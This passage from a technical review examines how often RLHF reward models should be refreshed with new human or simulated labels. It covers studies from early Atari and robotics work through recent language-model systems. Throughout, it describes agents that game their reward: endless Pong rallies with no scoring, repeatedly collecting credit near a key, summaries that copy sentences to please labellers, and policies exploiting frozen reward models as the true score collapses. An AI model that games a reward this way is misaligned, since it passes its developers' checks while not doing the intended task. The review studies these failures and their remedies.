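Here ε is the reward model's average error on the steps that the current policy takes, and α is the critic's own error. The bound is meant as intuition, and its proof assumes that the mix of situations the policy encounters stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a perfect critic, the bound allows a value error of up to 1 when ε is 0.01, and up to 1,000 when ε is 10. The same reward model can have either ε, depending on which steps the policy takes.

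Reward staleness is better measured by how much the policy's behaviour has changed since people labelled the reward model's training data than by how much time has passed. If a policy has barely changed in a million steps, its reward model is still up to date, but a robot that has just learned to stand up may need new labels after a few thousand steps.

### Collecting all the labels at the start

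In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested an extreme case by collecting every label at the beginning of training. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game. The normal Atari runs in this comparison used 5,500 labels, a difference too small to matter much.

The agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captures only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changes after the labelling ends.

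This can happen in Pong, where an untrained agent misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point. Comparisons of its clips therefore contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. Once the agent can return every ball, it no longer does anything the reward model has learned to penalize, and the model gives it little incentive to try for a point. The reward model has not learned part of the goal, which can happen even if the agent never finds a score that is too high, as the feeding robot did. A later round of labels would probably have helped, because an agent that can keep a rally going will sometimes win a point by accident.

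Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with the agent's learning. The experiment supports this when the labels come from an untrained agent's play, but it changed two things at once, because the reward model was never updated and never trained on competent play. A set of 5,000 labels collected in advance might have worked much better if it had covered a wide range of play.

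### Freezing a finished reward model

A 2018 test by Ibarz and colleagues avoids the second problem. They trained new agents on finished, frozen reward models taken from the best run in each of nine Atari games. Each reward model had trained on labels from every stage of learning.

Freezing the reward model brought no significant gain in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, new agents trained with the frozen model did much worse than agents trained together with their reward models. In these three games, the agents overoptimised the predicted reward, which kept rising as the true score collapsed. They had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that lost points in the game.

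Some loopholes came from imprecise timing in the learned rewards, which matched the true rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25. For example, if a reward model gives credit slightly before the agent picks up a key, the agent could step back and forth in front of the key and collect the credit repeatedly.

The original agents trained on versions of the same reward model without getting stuck like this. When such an agent starts to exploit a loophole, the behaviour appears in its clips, labelers mark it as bad, and its score falls. The finished reward model therefore contains corrections for the loopholes its own agent found. A new agent explores differently and can find other loopholes, which stay uncorrected because the reward model is frozen.

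Even with new labels, the correction takes time. Late in the 2018 runs, each iteration of 100,000 steps added about five labels, each comparing two randomly chosen clips. If a loophole takes up 2% of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of those ten clips starts in it is about 18%. At 20% of play, the chance is 89%. A loophole can therefore spread for several iterations before it shows up in the labeled clips. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues observed that during joint training the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

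The experiment is good evidence that continued labeling protects against an agent exploiting loopholes in the reward model, but weaker evidence of how often a frozen reward model fails, because it used only one reward model per game. Freezing the reward model did no comparable damage in the other six games.

### A reward that works for only one agent

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), studied the same kind of failure in simpler settings, where the researchers could repeat it many times. Their main task was Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. They alternated between training an agent and training a reward model for 50 rounds, with 40 synthetic comparisons per round. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents with the same algorithm.

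They varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps per run. The number of labels and rounds stayed the same, so the agent took 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds of labeling. For each setting, they did ten runs and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model, for a total of 50 new agents per setting.

With more training, the original agents got better but the new agents got worse, so the longest runs produced the least reusable reward models.

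McKinney and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the clips. In the one 8-million-step dataset they show, nearly all the clips have a high true reward, while the clips in a 1-million-step dataset cover the whole range. If the robot needs 300,000 steps to stop stumbling, then at 20,000 steps a round it stumbles through 15 rounds, and the stand-in for human labelers judges 600 comparisons of stumbling. At 160,000 steps a round, it stumbles through only about two rounds, or 80 comparisons. The original agent can already run, so it no longer needs to know which kind of stumbling is better, but a new agent starts by stumbling and gets poor guidance from the reward model.

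In a small grid world of 100 cells, however, longer training did not significantly hurt new agents. McKinney and colleagues think such a simple world leaves little room for a gradual decline, because the original agent either finds the best policy for each reward model or fails completely.

False high scores appeared in a larger grid world made of two halves joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents seldom left that half, so the labels gave little information about the outer one. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The researchers calculated these policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them by trial and error, so a false high score anywhere in the grid could draw them toward it.

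When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, all the new policies did at least as well as the original agents. Averaging helps because the networks' errors partly cancel. In the earlier example with 100 worthless behaviours, averaging five networks with independent errors would lower the highest false score from about 2.5 to 1.1, and the agent would keep its good behaviour. Real networks trained on the same labels share some of their errors, so the benefit is usually smaller. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, and an ensemble might also have prevented some of their failures. However, McKinney and colleagues warn that fixes for small problems may not carry over to large ones.

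These results mean that an agent can perform well even if its reward model is poor. Joint training can work as a series of corrections, each of which only has to improve the agent's current behavior. The agent's weights hold much of what it learned from earlier corrections, and training on the final reward model alone may not reproduce it. McKinney and colleagues go further and argue that a method which produces such a reward model doesn't really learn a reward function and is at most a way of learning a policy from preferences.

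A reward model needs to work without its original agent if researchers want to use it later to train a larger policy, or to inspect it to learn what people wanted. Training a new agent from scratch with the reward model is a sensible test of this, but few papers include it. If the goal is only to train one agent, such as a robot that does backflips, researchers can discard the reward model after training.

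But the test is stricter than many uses require, because the new agents in both studies got no new labels. An old reward model may still be a good starting point if people also label the new agent's behaviour. The few-shot method that pretrained its reward model on related tasks did this and needed only about 100 new labels.

### How much delay is too much?

A frozen reward model is the extreme case of delay, in which the next update never comes. The failures above show that updates matter, but not whether it matters if labels arrive a minute or a day late.

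No published experiment appears to vary the delay of the labels while keeping everything else the same. The Half-Cheetah experiment comes fairly close, because it made the gap between rounds of labels up to eight times longer. The original agents still improved with gaps of 160,000 steps, so the delay can't have been disastrous for them. But they also got eight times as much training, which could have hidden any harm from the delay. The true reward in that task is also unusually simple. It depends mostly on running speed, so a reward model that has learned "faster is better" stays useful for a long time.

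Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the age of the behaviour that gets labelled. A label on an old clip gives the reward model much the same information as a label that arrives late. They started with PEBBLE and calculated how likely the current policy was to act as the agent does in the clips PEBBLE chose for labelling. The likelihood was low, which means PEBBLE was using labels on behaviour the agent had stopped producing.

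Their version chose clips only from the agent's last few episodes, usually ten, while PEBBLE chose from the last 100. This change alone clearly improved performance on three walking and running tasks. The full method also replayed recent experience more often and cut each labelled pair into many shorter ones. On the Walker walking task with 100 synthetic labels, it scored 803 on average, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. It also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 labels from real people.

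Hu and colleagues then tried choosing clips from the last 5, 10 or 50 episodes. With 50, the method showed no improvement on the Quadruped running task. Fifty episodes are 50,000 steps, so the average clip was about 25,000 steps old. Even a moderate delay may therefore be harmful on this task. Fewer episodes were not always better, though, because clips from only a few episodes tend to look alike and comparing them reveals less. The number of episodes changes both the age and variety of the clips, so this isn't a clean test of delay either.

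Hu and colleagues deliberately make the reward model accurate only around the current policy. This helps the agent trained alongside it, but the Half-Cheetah results on reusing reward models suggest that such a model would guide a new agent poorly. Hu and colleagues did not train new agents on their frozen reward models, so nobody knows how large this problem is.

In their runs on the two Quadruped tasks, the labels ran out partway through training, after about 300,000 steps. Their agents did better early on than agents trained on the true reward, but their progress stalled after the labelling stopped. They finished at 670 on walking and 496 on running, against 925 and 660 for the agents trained on the true reward. In a separate experiment with more labels, spread over the whole run, their agents often learned faster than those trained on the true reward and scored higher on Quadruped running.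 Either the extra labels or the continued updates could explain these better results.

How often the reward model trains between batches of labels seems to matter less. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes an agent whose behaviour gets new labels every ten episodes. Updating the reward model more than once per batch brought no measurable benefit, which is unsurprising because the extra updates added no new information about what people wanted.

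In the 2018 Atari runs, each six-hour gap between human labelling sessions was 2.4% of a full run, and most of the agents still learned well. But nobody tried a shorter or longer gap with the same annotators.

Shorter gaps between reward model updates aren't always better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the interval between rounds of labels as a trade-off. If it is too short, some of the information in the labels is wasted, and if it is too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Work on language models also suggests that more frequent updates aren't always needed or helpful. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), retraining the reward model only once every several policy updates was enough to beat the standard methods. In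 *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), updating the reward model carelessly during training worked worse than keeping it frozen.

Frequent updates also fail to correct the reward model when it scores a behavior so low that the robot stops trying it. If the model scores hopping too high, the robot hops more, hopping fills the clips, and new labels lower the score. But if walking is scored too low, the robot stops walking, so people see no clips of it and can't say they prefer it, however quickly their labels arrive. Labels can correct that score only after the robot tries walking again, for instance because of an entropy bonus.

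## How often is a language model's reward model refreshed with new labels?

The best-documented language-model projects collect new labels in batches, usually a week or more apart, and train the policy against a frozen reward model in between. An earlier project refreshed the reward model while the policy was training. It got good results on some tasks, but the researchers found the system so hard to run that they recommended batches instead.

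### Refreshing in mid-run

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and refreshed its reward model 19 times during a run. Their program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that labellers never ran out of work.

The program spaced the refreshes evenly by label count, and most labels came early, so the reward model changed often at first and rarely later. If the refreshes split the run's labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 50,000 of the two million episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy then trained for the final 450,000 episodes against a frozen reward model.

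For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with a frozen reward model, using the same number of labels, all collected on the pretrained model's text. Refreshing made no difference on two style tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive way. Human judges preferred the policy with the refreshed reward model 50% and 52% of the time. They preferred its summaries more often, for 64% of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, which conflicts with the 64% in its results table.

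The style tasks may have been too easy to need fresh labels. A pretrained language model can already tell happy text from sad text, and 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000. Training on summarization changed the policy more. By the end, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles, while the pretrained model mostly used its own wording. Labels on the pretrained model's summaries therefore covered little of what the trained policy wrote.

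The gain from refreshing on summaries is uncertain, because training runs vary a lot and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat them with human labellers. In the same set of comparisons, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so chance can probably produce gaps almost as large as the gain from refreshing.

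The judges were also unreliable. They preferred the copying policy's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccurate summaries, and some probably took the shortcut of only checking whether the sentences came from the original. The final judges followed the same instructions, so their votes are good evidence that refreshing helped the policy please these labellers, but weaker evidence that it improved the summaries.

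### Why the researchers recommended batches

Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the live system for their failure to notice the copying problem. Labels had to come back quickly, so the labelling company, Scale AI, had to adapt its quality checks. By the time a check identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

Scale checked labellers' work by mixing in test questions with known answers, using text from the pretrained model. At first these looked just like the real questions, but as the policy changed during training, a labeller could have told them apart.

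The software was also difficult because labelling, reward training and policy training all ran as parts of one system. A bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch off live labelling to find it. One bug reversed the sign of the reward during an overnight run. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only such text, and the run finished before the researchers woke up. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run that was going wrong.

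Collecting labels in batches avoids most of these problems. It works like the synchronous Atari loop, but with much longer turns. Researchers can check each batch before using it and test each part of the system separately.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training new reward models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's latest models and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. The researchers added these choices to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those reward models to train new policies. They collected 22,000 comparisons this way, or about 4,400 a week.

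They call this "online" training, but each round trained a new policy instead of continuing with the old one. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would make the comparisons less informative. To limit this, the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

Fresh labels were meant to make the reward models more reliable on very good answers. Bai and colleagues had split an earlier dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. Few labelled answers were good enough for a reward model to learn what distinguishes the best ones, and a newly trained policy produces more good answers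 to label.

To measure the benefit, they trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons covered only answers from the initial model. The other was split evenly among comparisons of the initial model's answers, comparisons from the weekly rounds, and comparisons of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

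The experiment rules out the larger dataset as an explanation and shows that labels on better answers are more useful. It doesn't test whether refreshing the reward model during training helps, because both policies trained against a frozen reward model. The researchers thought the crowdworkers probably improved over the project, so the mixture may also have had better labels.

Labels get harder to learn from as the policy improves. The final reward model predicted 74% of people's choices between the initial model's answers, but only 67% of their choices between answers from the weekly rounds.

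### Llama 2's growing batches

Meta followed a similar plan on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. To keep the reward model accurate, the researchers collected labels on the latest policy's answers before training the next version of the policy. They trained five successive versions with RLHF, about one for every three batches.

Meta's first batch had 5,561 comparisons and its last had 249,356, about 45 times as many. The last seven batches contained 80% of all the labels, while the Atari schedule collected 25% in the second half of a run. Meta's batches grew mainly because it kept hiring annotators, who also became faster with practice, so the growth is not evidence that late labels are more valuable. As the policy improved, annotators more often found the two answers about equally good, so each later label probably held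 less information.

Meta used rejection sampling for the first four versions. The latest policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the next policy learned to imitate it. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained on the best answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem, although *Llama 2* gives no figures for this.

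The fifth version also trained with PPO. A PPO run had 200 to 400 iterations with 512 answers each, so the policy generated between 100,000 and 200,000 answers against a frozen reward model. The 2019 system's gaps between refreshes covered a range that includes these numbers. Refreshing in batches can therefore be about as frequent as refreshing mid-run, measured by how much the policy trains between refreshes.

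Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety from the third version on. Those ratings could easily be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, because it was trained to maximise their scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the last version still won over 60% of comparisons. Human raters found the largest model about as helpful as ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties.

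None of this measures the effect of refreshing, because each version also had more labels and sometimes a different training method. Meta checked for overoptimisation by scoring its policies with a separate reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores didn't diverge, and the researchers suspected the regular updates had helped.

### Keeping the policy near labelled answers

When the reward model stays frozen for long, the policy needs some other restraint to keep it from drifting towards answers unlike any that people have labelled. Language-model systems usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

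reward = reward model's score − β × log(π(answer) / ρ(answer))

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, ρ(answer) is the probability that the initial model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

For a frozen reward model, the policy that maximizes this reward writes each answer with probability proportional to ρ(answer) × exp(score / β). Suppose ordinary answers score 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives 3 to a nonsense answer that the initial model would write once in a million times. With β = 0.5, this policy writes the nonsense answer about 400 times as often as the initial model, or only 0.04% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(30), about ten trillion, and the policy writes the nonsense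 answer almost every time.

The penalty works because people have rarely labelled the answers that the initial model rarely writes. It also keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it, a policy trained to write positive text produced phrases like "These These These sound flowed instantly". In their style tasks with human labels, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats. For a continuation of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), 10 nats means that each token the policy writes is, on average, about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the initial model.

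But the penalty applies to every change, including improvements. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward gained was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. A strict penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate but limits how much it can improve. New labels on the policy's answers make the reward model accurate over a wider range, so the policy can safely move further.

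### What to keep from earlier rounds

A team that refreshes its reward model must decide whether to keep the old labels, the old reward models and the old policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested these choices over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and made 1,000 comparisons per round. The reward models trained on its choices had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the policy had 410 million. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies could move far enough to overoptimise.

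Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far (4,000 comparisons by round four) gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Training it on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all four rounds did only slightly better than training it on the latest 1,000. The number of labels therefore seems to matter more than having labels from different rounds.

Fresh labels also help when the reward model trains on the same number of labels each round. When Wolf and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from the initial model, round four differed from round one mainly in which policy had written the labelled answers. The policy's true score turned negative beyond about 200 nats in round one but stayed positive in round four. This is the clearest evidence here that labels on a newer policy's answers make the reward model harder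 to exploit, but it comes from only four runs, while most other settings had eight.

Combining old reward models was less useful. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close, by round four, to the results from keeping all the labels.

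Continuing to train the previous round's policy worked worst. These policies overoptimised in the early rounds and did not recover, and their average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the old policy's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover. Restarting from the initial model, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds, was the most reliable.

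The Atari agents never had their weights reset and still learned well, probably because their reward models changed hundreds of times per run, so new labels could correct bad behavior before it became entrenched. In the language-model experiment, each policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps before the next labels arrived. A policy may be more likely to need a restart when new labels arrive less often.

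Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Larger models with stronger KL penalties may need a different number of rounds.

### Updating after every 64 labels

Retraining the language model and reward model after each batch takes a lot of computation if the batches are small. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this by making small updates to both models as the labels came in. They compared four methods on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, using up to 200,000 simulated labels.

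| Method | New labels between reward-model updates | Source of the labelled answers | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | No updates after the labels are in | Initial model | Trains once |
| Periodic | 25,600 (400 batches of 64) | Latest trained policy | Restarts from the initial model |
| Online | 64 | Current policy | Continues training |
| Online with uncertainty-guided questions | 64 | Current policy | Continues training |

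Over 200,000 labels, the periodic method trains about eight reward models from scratch, while the online methods make 3,125 small updates. One online cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulated labeller compares two randomly chosen answers for each prompt.
3. The reward model makes one update on these 64 choices.
4. The policy makes an update using the labelled pairs and, for each prompt, the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
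5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts and makes another update, using the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring answers. This step needs no labels.

The reward model estimates the probability p that the first answer in a pair beats the second, and the policy's update makes the first answer more likely in proportion to p − 1/2. If p is 0.73, the signal is +0.23 for the first answer and, with the order reversed, −0.23 for the second.

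The update also includes a KL penalty, measured from a running average of the policy's own weights instead of from the initial model. The policy can therefore move far from the initial model over thousands of updates but can't change too much at once. This suits an online method, since fresh labels keep extending the range in which the reward model is accurate.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a version from before the collapse, or delaying it with a lower learning rate, gave worse results than the new method. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. A nudge of 0.02, for example, would change the signals above to +0.25 and −0.21.

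They don't explain why this works. A likely reason is that making an answer less likely doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, so repeated negative signals can push it towards text it has never written and nobody has judged. With the nudge, the two signals add up to slightly more than zero, which slightly favours the kinds of answers the policy already writes. If the reward model can't tell two answers apart, both become slightly more likely.

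### How much of the gain comes from frequent updates?

The version that uses uncertainty to choose questions needed less than a tenth of the offline method's 200,000 labels. It requests a label for the two answers whose comparison its 100 small reward networks disagree on most. It therefore needed fewer labels because of both frequent updates and better questions.

Comparing the offline and periodic methods best isolates the effect of refreshing, because both use the same update rules and choose pairs in the same way. The periodic method did much better. Even with 25,600 labels between refreshes, labels on the policy's recent answers were clearly more useful than further labels on the initial model's answers.

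The online method also did much better than the offline one. It updates every 64 labels, while the periodic method updates every 25,600. It also uses the nudge, learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, trains on extra prompts, and never restarts the policy, so comparing it with the periodic method can't show how much of any difference in performance comes from the update interval. Asghari and colleagues write that the benefit grows as the interval shrinks, but their periodic experiments used only one interval.

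That interval also means that the periodic method has not yet trained its first policy at 20,000 labels, so it has no bearing on the tenfold figure. A periodic run with a few thousand labels per round, like Anthropic's, would have been a stronger comparison at that point.

The labels came from a simulated labeller, a reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. The experiment used the same simulator to score the final policies, so a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster would also learn any bias in them faster and score better as a result. The simulator also produces labels immediately and by consistent standards, so the experiment avoids the labelling problems that made the 2019 system so hard to run.

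The researchers also project that their method would need only a million labels to match a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted this curve to the results for each method:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The constants a and b determine where the curve starts and how quickly it rises. The offline results stop at 200,000 labels, so a billion is 5,000 times beyond the data, and a small error in b greatly changes the estimate. Suppose b is 0.10 for the offline method and it needs a billion labels to reach a certain win rate. If b were 0.12 and the curve still passed through the same point at 200,000 labels, about 240 million would be enough, and the gain would fall from 1,000-fold to 240-fold. The thousandfold gain is therefore a guess about an untested range, whereas the tenfold gain was measured, though only with simulated labels.

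### Schedules disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the more detailed recent accounts of a commercial system, describes how Meta trained the language models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. After releasing a version, it collected new conversations and annotators' preferences, retrained the reward models, and used them to train the next version.

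The team compromised on how much to change the policy in each cycle, since too little change slows progress and too much causes the policy to overfit to reward models trained on the previous version's conversations. To catch overfitting, the team evaluated new versions with a second kind of reward model that it did not use in the reinforcement learning.

In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply. But each version also changed the training data and other parts of the process, so the trials don't show how much the new reward models contributed or whether six weeks was a good interval. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that the characters were more helpful or that users were better off.

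The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RLHF as an ongoing process in which repeated updates to both the preference data and the reward models are normal practice. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and Lambert treats this training as a separate stage. A program can check those answers, so that stage needs no human preference labels to stay current.

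Not every project collects new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses an existing public reward model and no new human annotation. It takes its RLHF prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released with its 2022 work but does not use that dataset's preference labels. Instead, the reward model scores the new policy's answers.

That reward model belongs to the family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose developers refreshed it repeatedly while building it. In each round, people and language models labelled comparisons similar to those that the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. This suits a reward model that many teams will use, because it has to work on a wide range of answers. But the developers chose what to label based on the reward model's errors on existing data, not on the behaviour of any one policy in training. If a later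 policy finds a new way to earn undeserved reward, no new human labels will correct it.

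## Can the reward model be updated at every policy step without new human labels?

It can, and several recent systems do this. The reward model then has to learn from other signals, such as reference answers, the policy's outputs or the reward model's own earlier scores. How far the updated reward model can be trusted depends mainly on which signals it learns from.

People can't label answers fast enough to update the reward model at every policy step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, updated the policy and the reward model about every five and a half minutes, on 32 prompts at a time. To label even one pair of answers per prompt, someone would have had to make a comparison every ten seconds for 29 hours. Asghari and colleagues also made very frequent updates, but they used a simulated labeller to supply fresh preference labels.

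### Cooper: labels from reference answers

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained language models on maths problems with known answers. Each training step has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. The reward model scores each one, with the problem and the reference answer as inputs. The policy then updates towards the answers that score above the average for that problem, an algorithm known as GRPO.
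2. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, finds an answer among the 16 that matches the reference. A second language model rewrites it to end in a wrong result, and Math-Verify checks that the result is wrong. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten copy.

Math-Verify could supply the reward directly, but it rejects correct answers in unusual formats. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. Cooper therefore uses it only to find answers that are almost certainly right.

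Suppose the problem is 17 × 6, with the reference answer 102 and four answers instead of 16, and the reward model gives a wrong answer the highest score. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average (0.5), divided by the standard deviation (0.22).

| Answer | Correct? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| B | Yes | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| C | No | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| D | No | 0.2 | −1.34 |

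The policy update makes C much more likely, so the policy gets worse at this problem.

Next, the reward model updates. Math-Verify picks A, and the second language model makes a copy of A with the result changed to 112. Suppose the reward model gives this copy a score of 0.5. The scores in the table are raw scores mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The raw score is 0.41 for A and 0 for the copy, so by the Bradley-Terry formula, A has a 60% chance of being the better answer. The loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the update pushes the two raw scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

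The pair doesn't include C, the answer that the reward model got most wrong. C's score falls only if the reward model learns from A and its copy to give the final result more weight. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, Math-Verify finds no correct one to build a pair from, so the reward model isn't trained on that problem. These may be the problems where the policy earns the most undeserved reward.

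Hong and colleagues tested Cooper on two small language models. These are the average accuracies on five maths benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The averages here are calculated from the five separate scores. The paper's printed averages for Qwen, 38.9% with the frozen reward model and 54.9% without training, don't match those scores.

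With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed around step 120 as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is good evidence that the updates stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model. But Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point, which could easily be chance, so anyone with reference answers could do almost as well without a reward model.

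### Mutual-Taught: newer answers count as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used no reference answers in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They trained the policy against a fixed reward model, then had the old and new policies answer the same prompts. They treated the new policy's answer as the better one and trained the reward model on these pairs before the next round of policy training.

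Mutual-Taught therefore alternates between training the policy and training the reward model in long rounds, instead of updating the reward model at every step. It follows the pattern of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and refitting a model to the estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the ideal distribution of answers.

The labels are right only if the policy has improved. Shi and colleagues kept the version of the policy that most often outscored the old one, and stopped if it did so less than 60% of the time. They also discarded pairs in which the new answer scored much lower than the old one. Both safeguards rely on the reward model's own scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model would pass them.

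The policy still improved on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers with those of a reference model. After adjusting for answer length, its win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, while similar training with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. That gain came entirely from reasoning questions, since the changes in the other three categories cancelled out.

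The final method mixed old-versus-new pairs with pairs labelled by the original reward model. Using only the pairs labelled by the original reward model lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points, to about the level reached with the frozen reward model, so training the reward model on its own labels seems to have added almost nothing by itself. Using only old-versus-new pairs lowered the policy's score less but made the reward model slightly less accurate.

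### R2M: the policy's internal states as an extra input

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, introduced R2M, which updates the reward model at every step. Its reward model takes the policy's hidden states as an extra input. These are the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes an answer. They change as the policy trains, even if the text stays the same, so they carry information about how the policy has changed. Each step works as follows:

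1. The policy writes four or eight answers per prompt, depending on the task, and the reward model scores them from the text and the hidden states.
2. The policy updates on those scores.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer counts as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse. The reward model trains on this pair, using the policy's latest hidden states.

In the multiplication example, R2M would pair C with D. Their raw scores are 1.39 and −1.39, so the reward model already gives C a 94% chance of being better. If the new hidden states leave the scores unchanged, the loss is 0.06 and the update pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.06. This push is about a seventh as strong as the one in the Cooper example, but it raises the score of C, a wrong answer, and this can happen at every step.

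Huang and colleagues added a second term to the loss to widen the gaps between scores when the answers become similar. But the term standardizes the scores first, so doubling all the gaps doesn't change its value. The term is lowest when one answer scores far above the others, which again favours the answer that the reward model already ranks first.

With Llama-3-8B as the policy, R2M nevertheless achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% with a frozen reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training.

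Another version updated only the reward model's final scoring layer and did not use hidden states. It reached 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2, but on summaries of Reddit posts it won only 66.9% of comparisons, against 75.3% for the frozen reward model and 81.6% for R2M. The reward model may have reinforced its own errors by training on its own labels, but extra training beforehand on existing preference labels gave a similar result (67.3%), so its own labels may not be the cause.

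Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's average error:

error ≤ √(1 − γ) × C + shift × L

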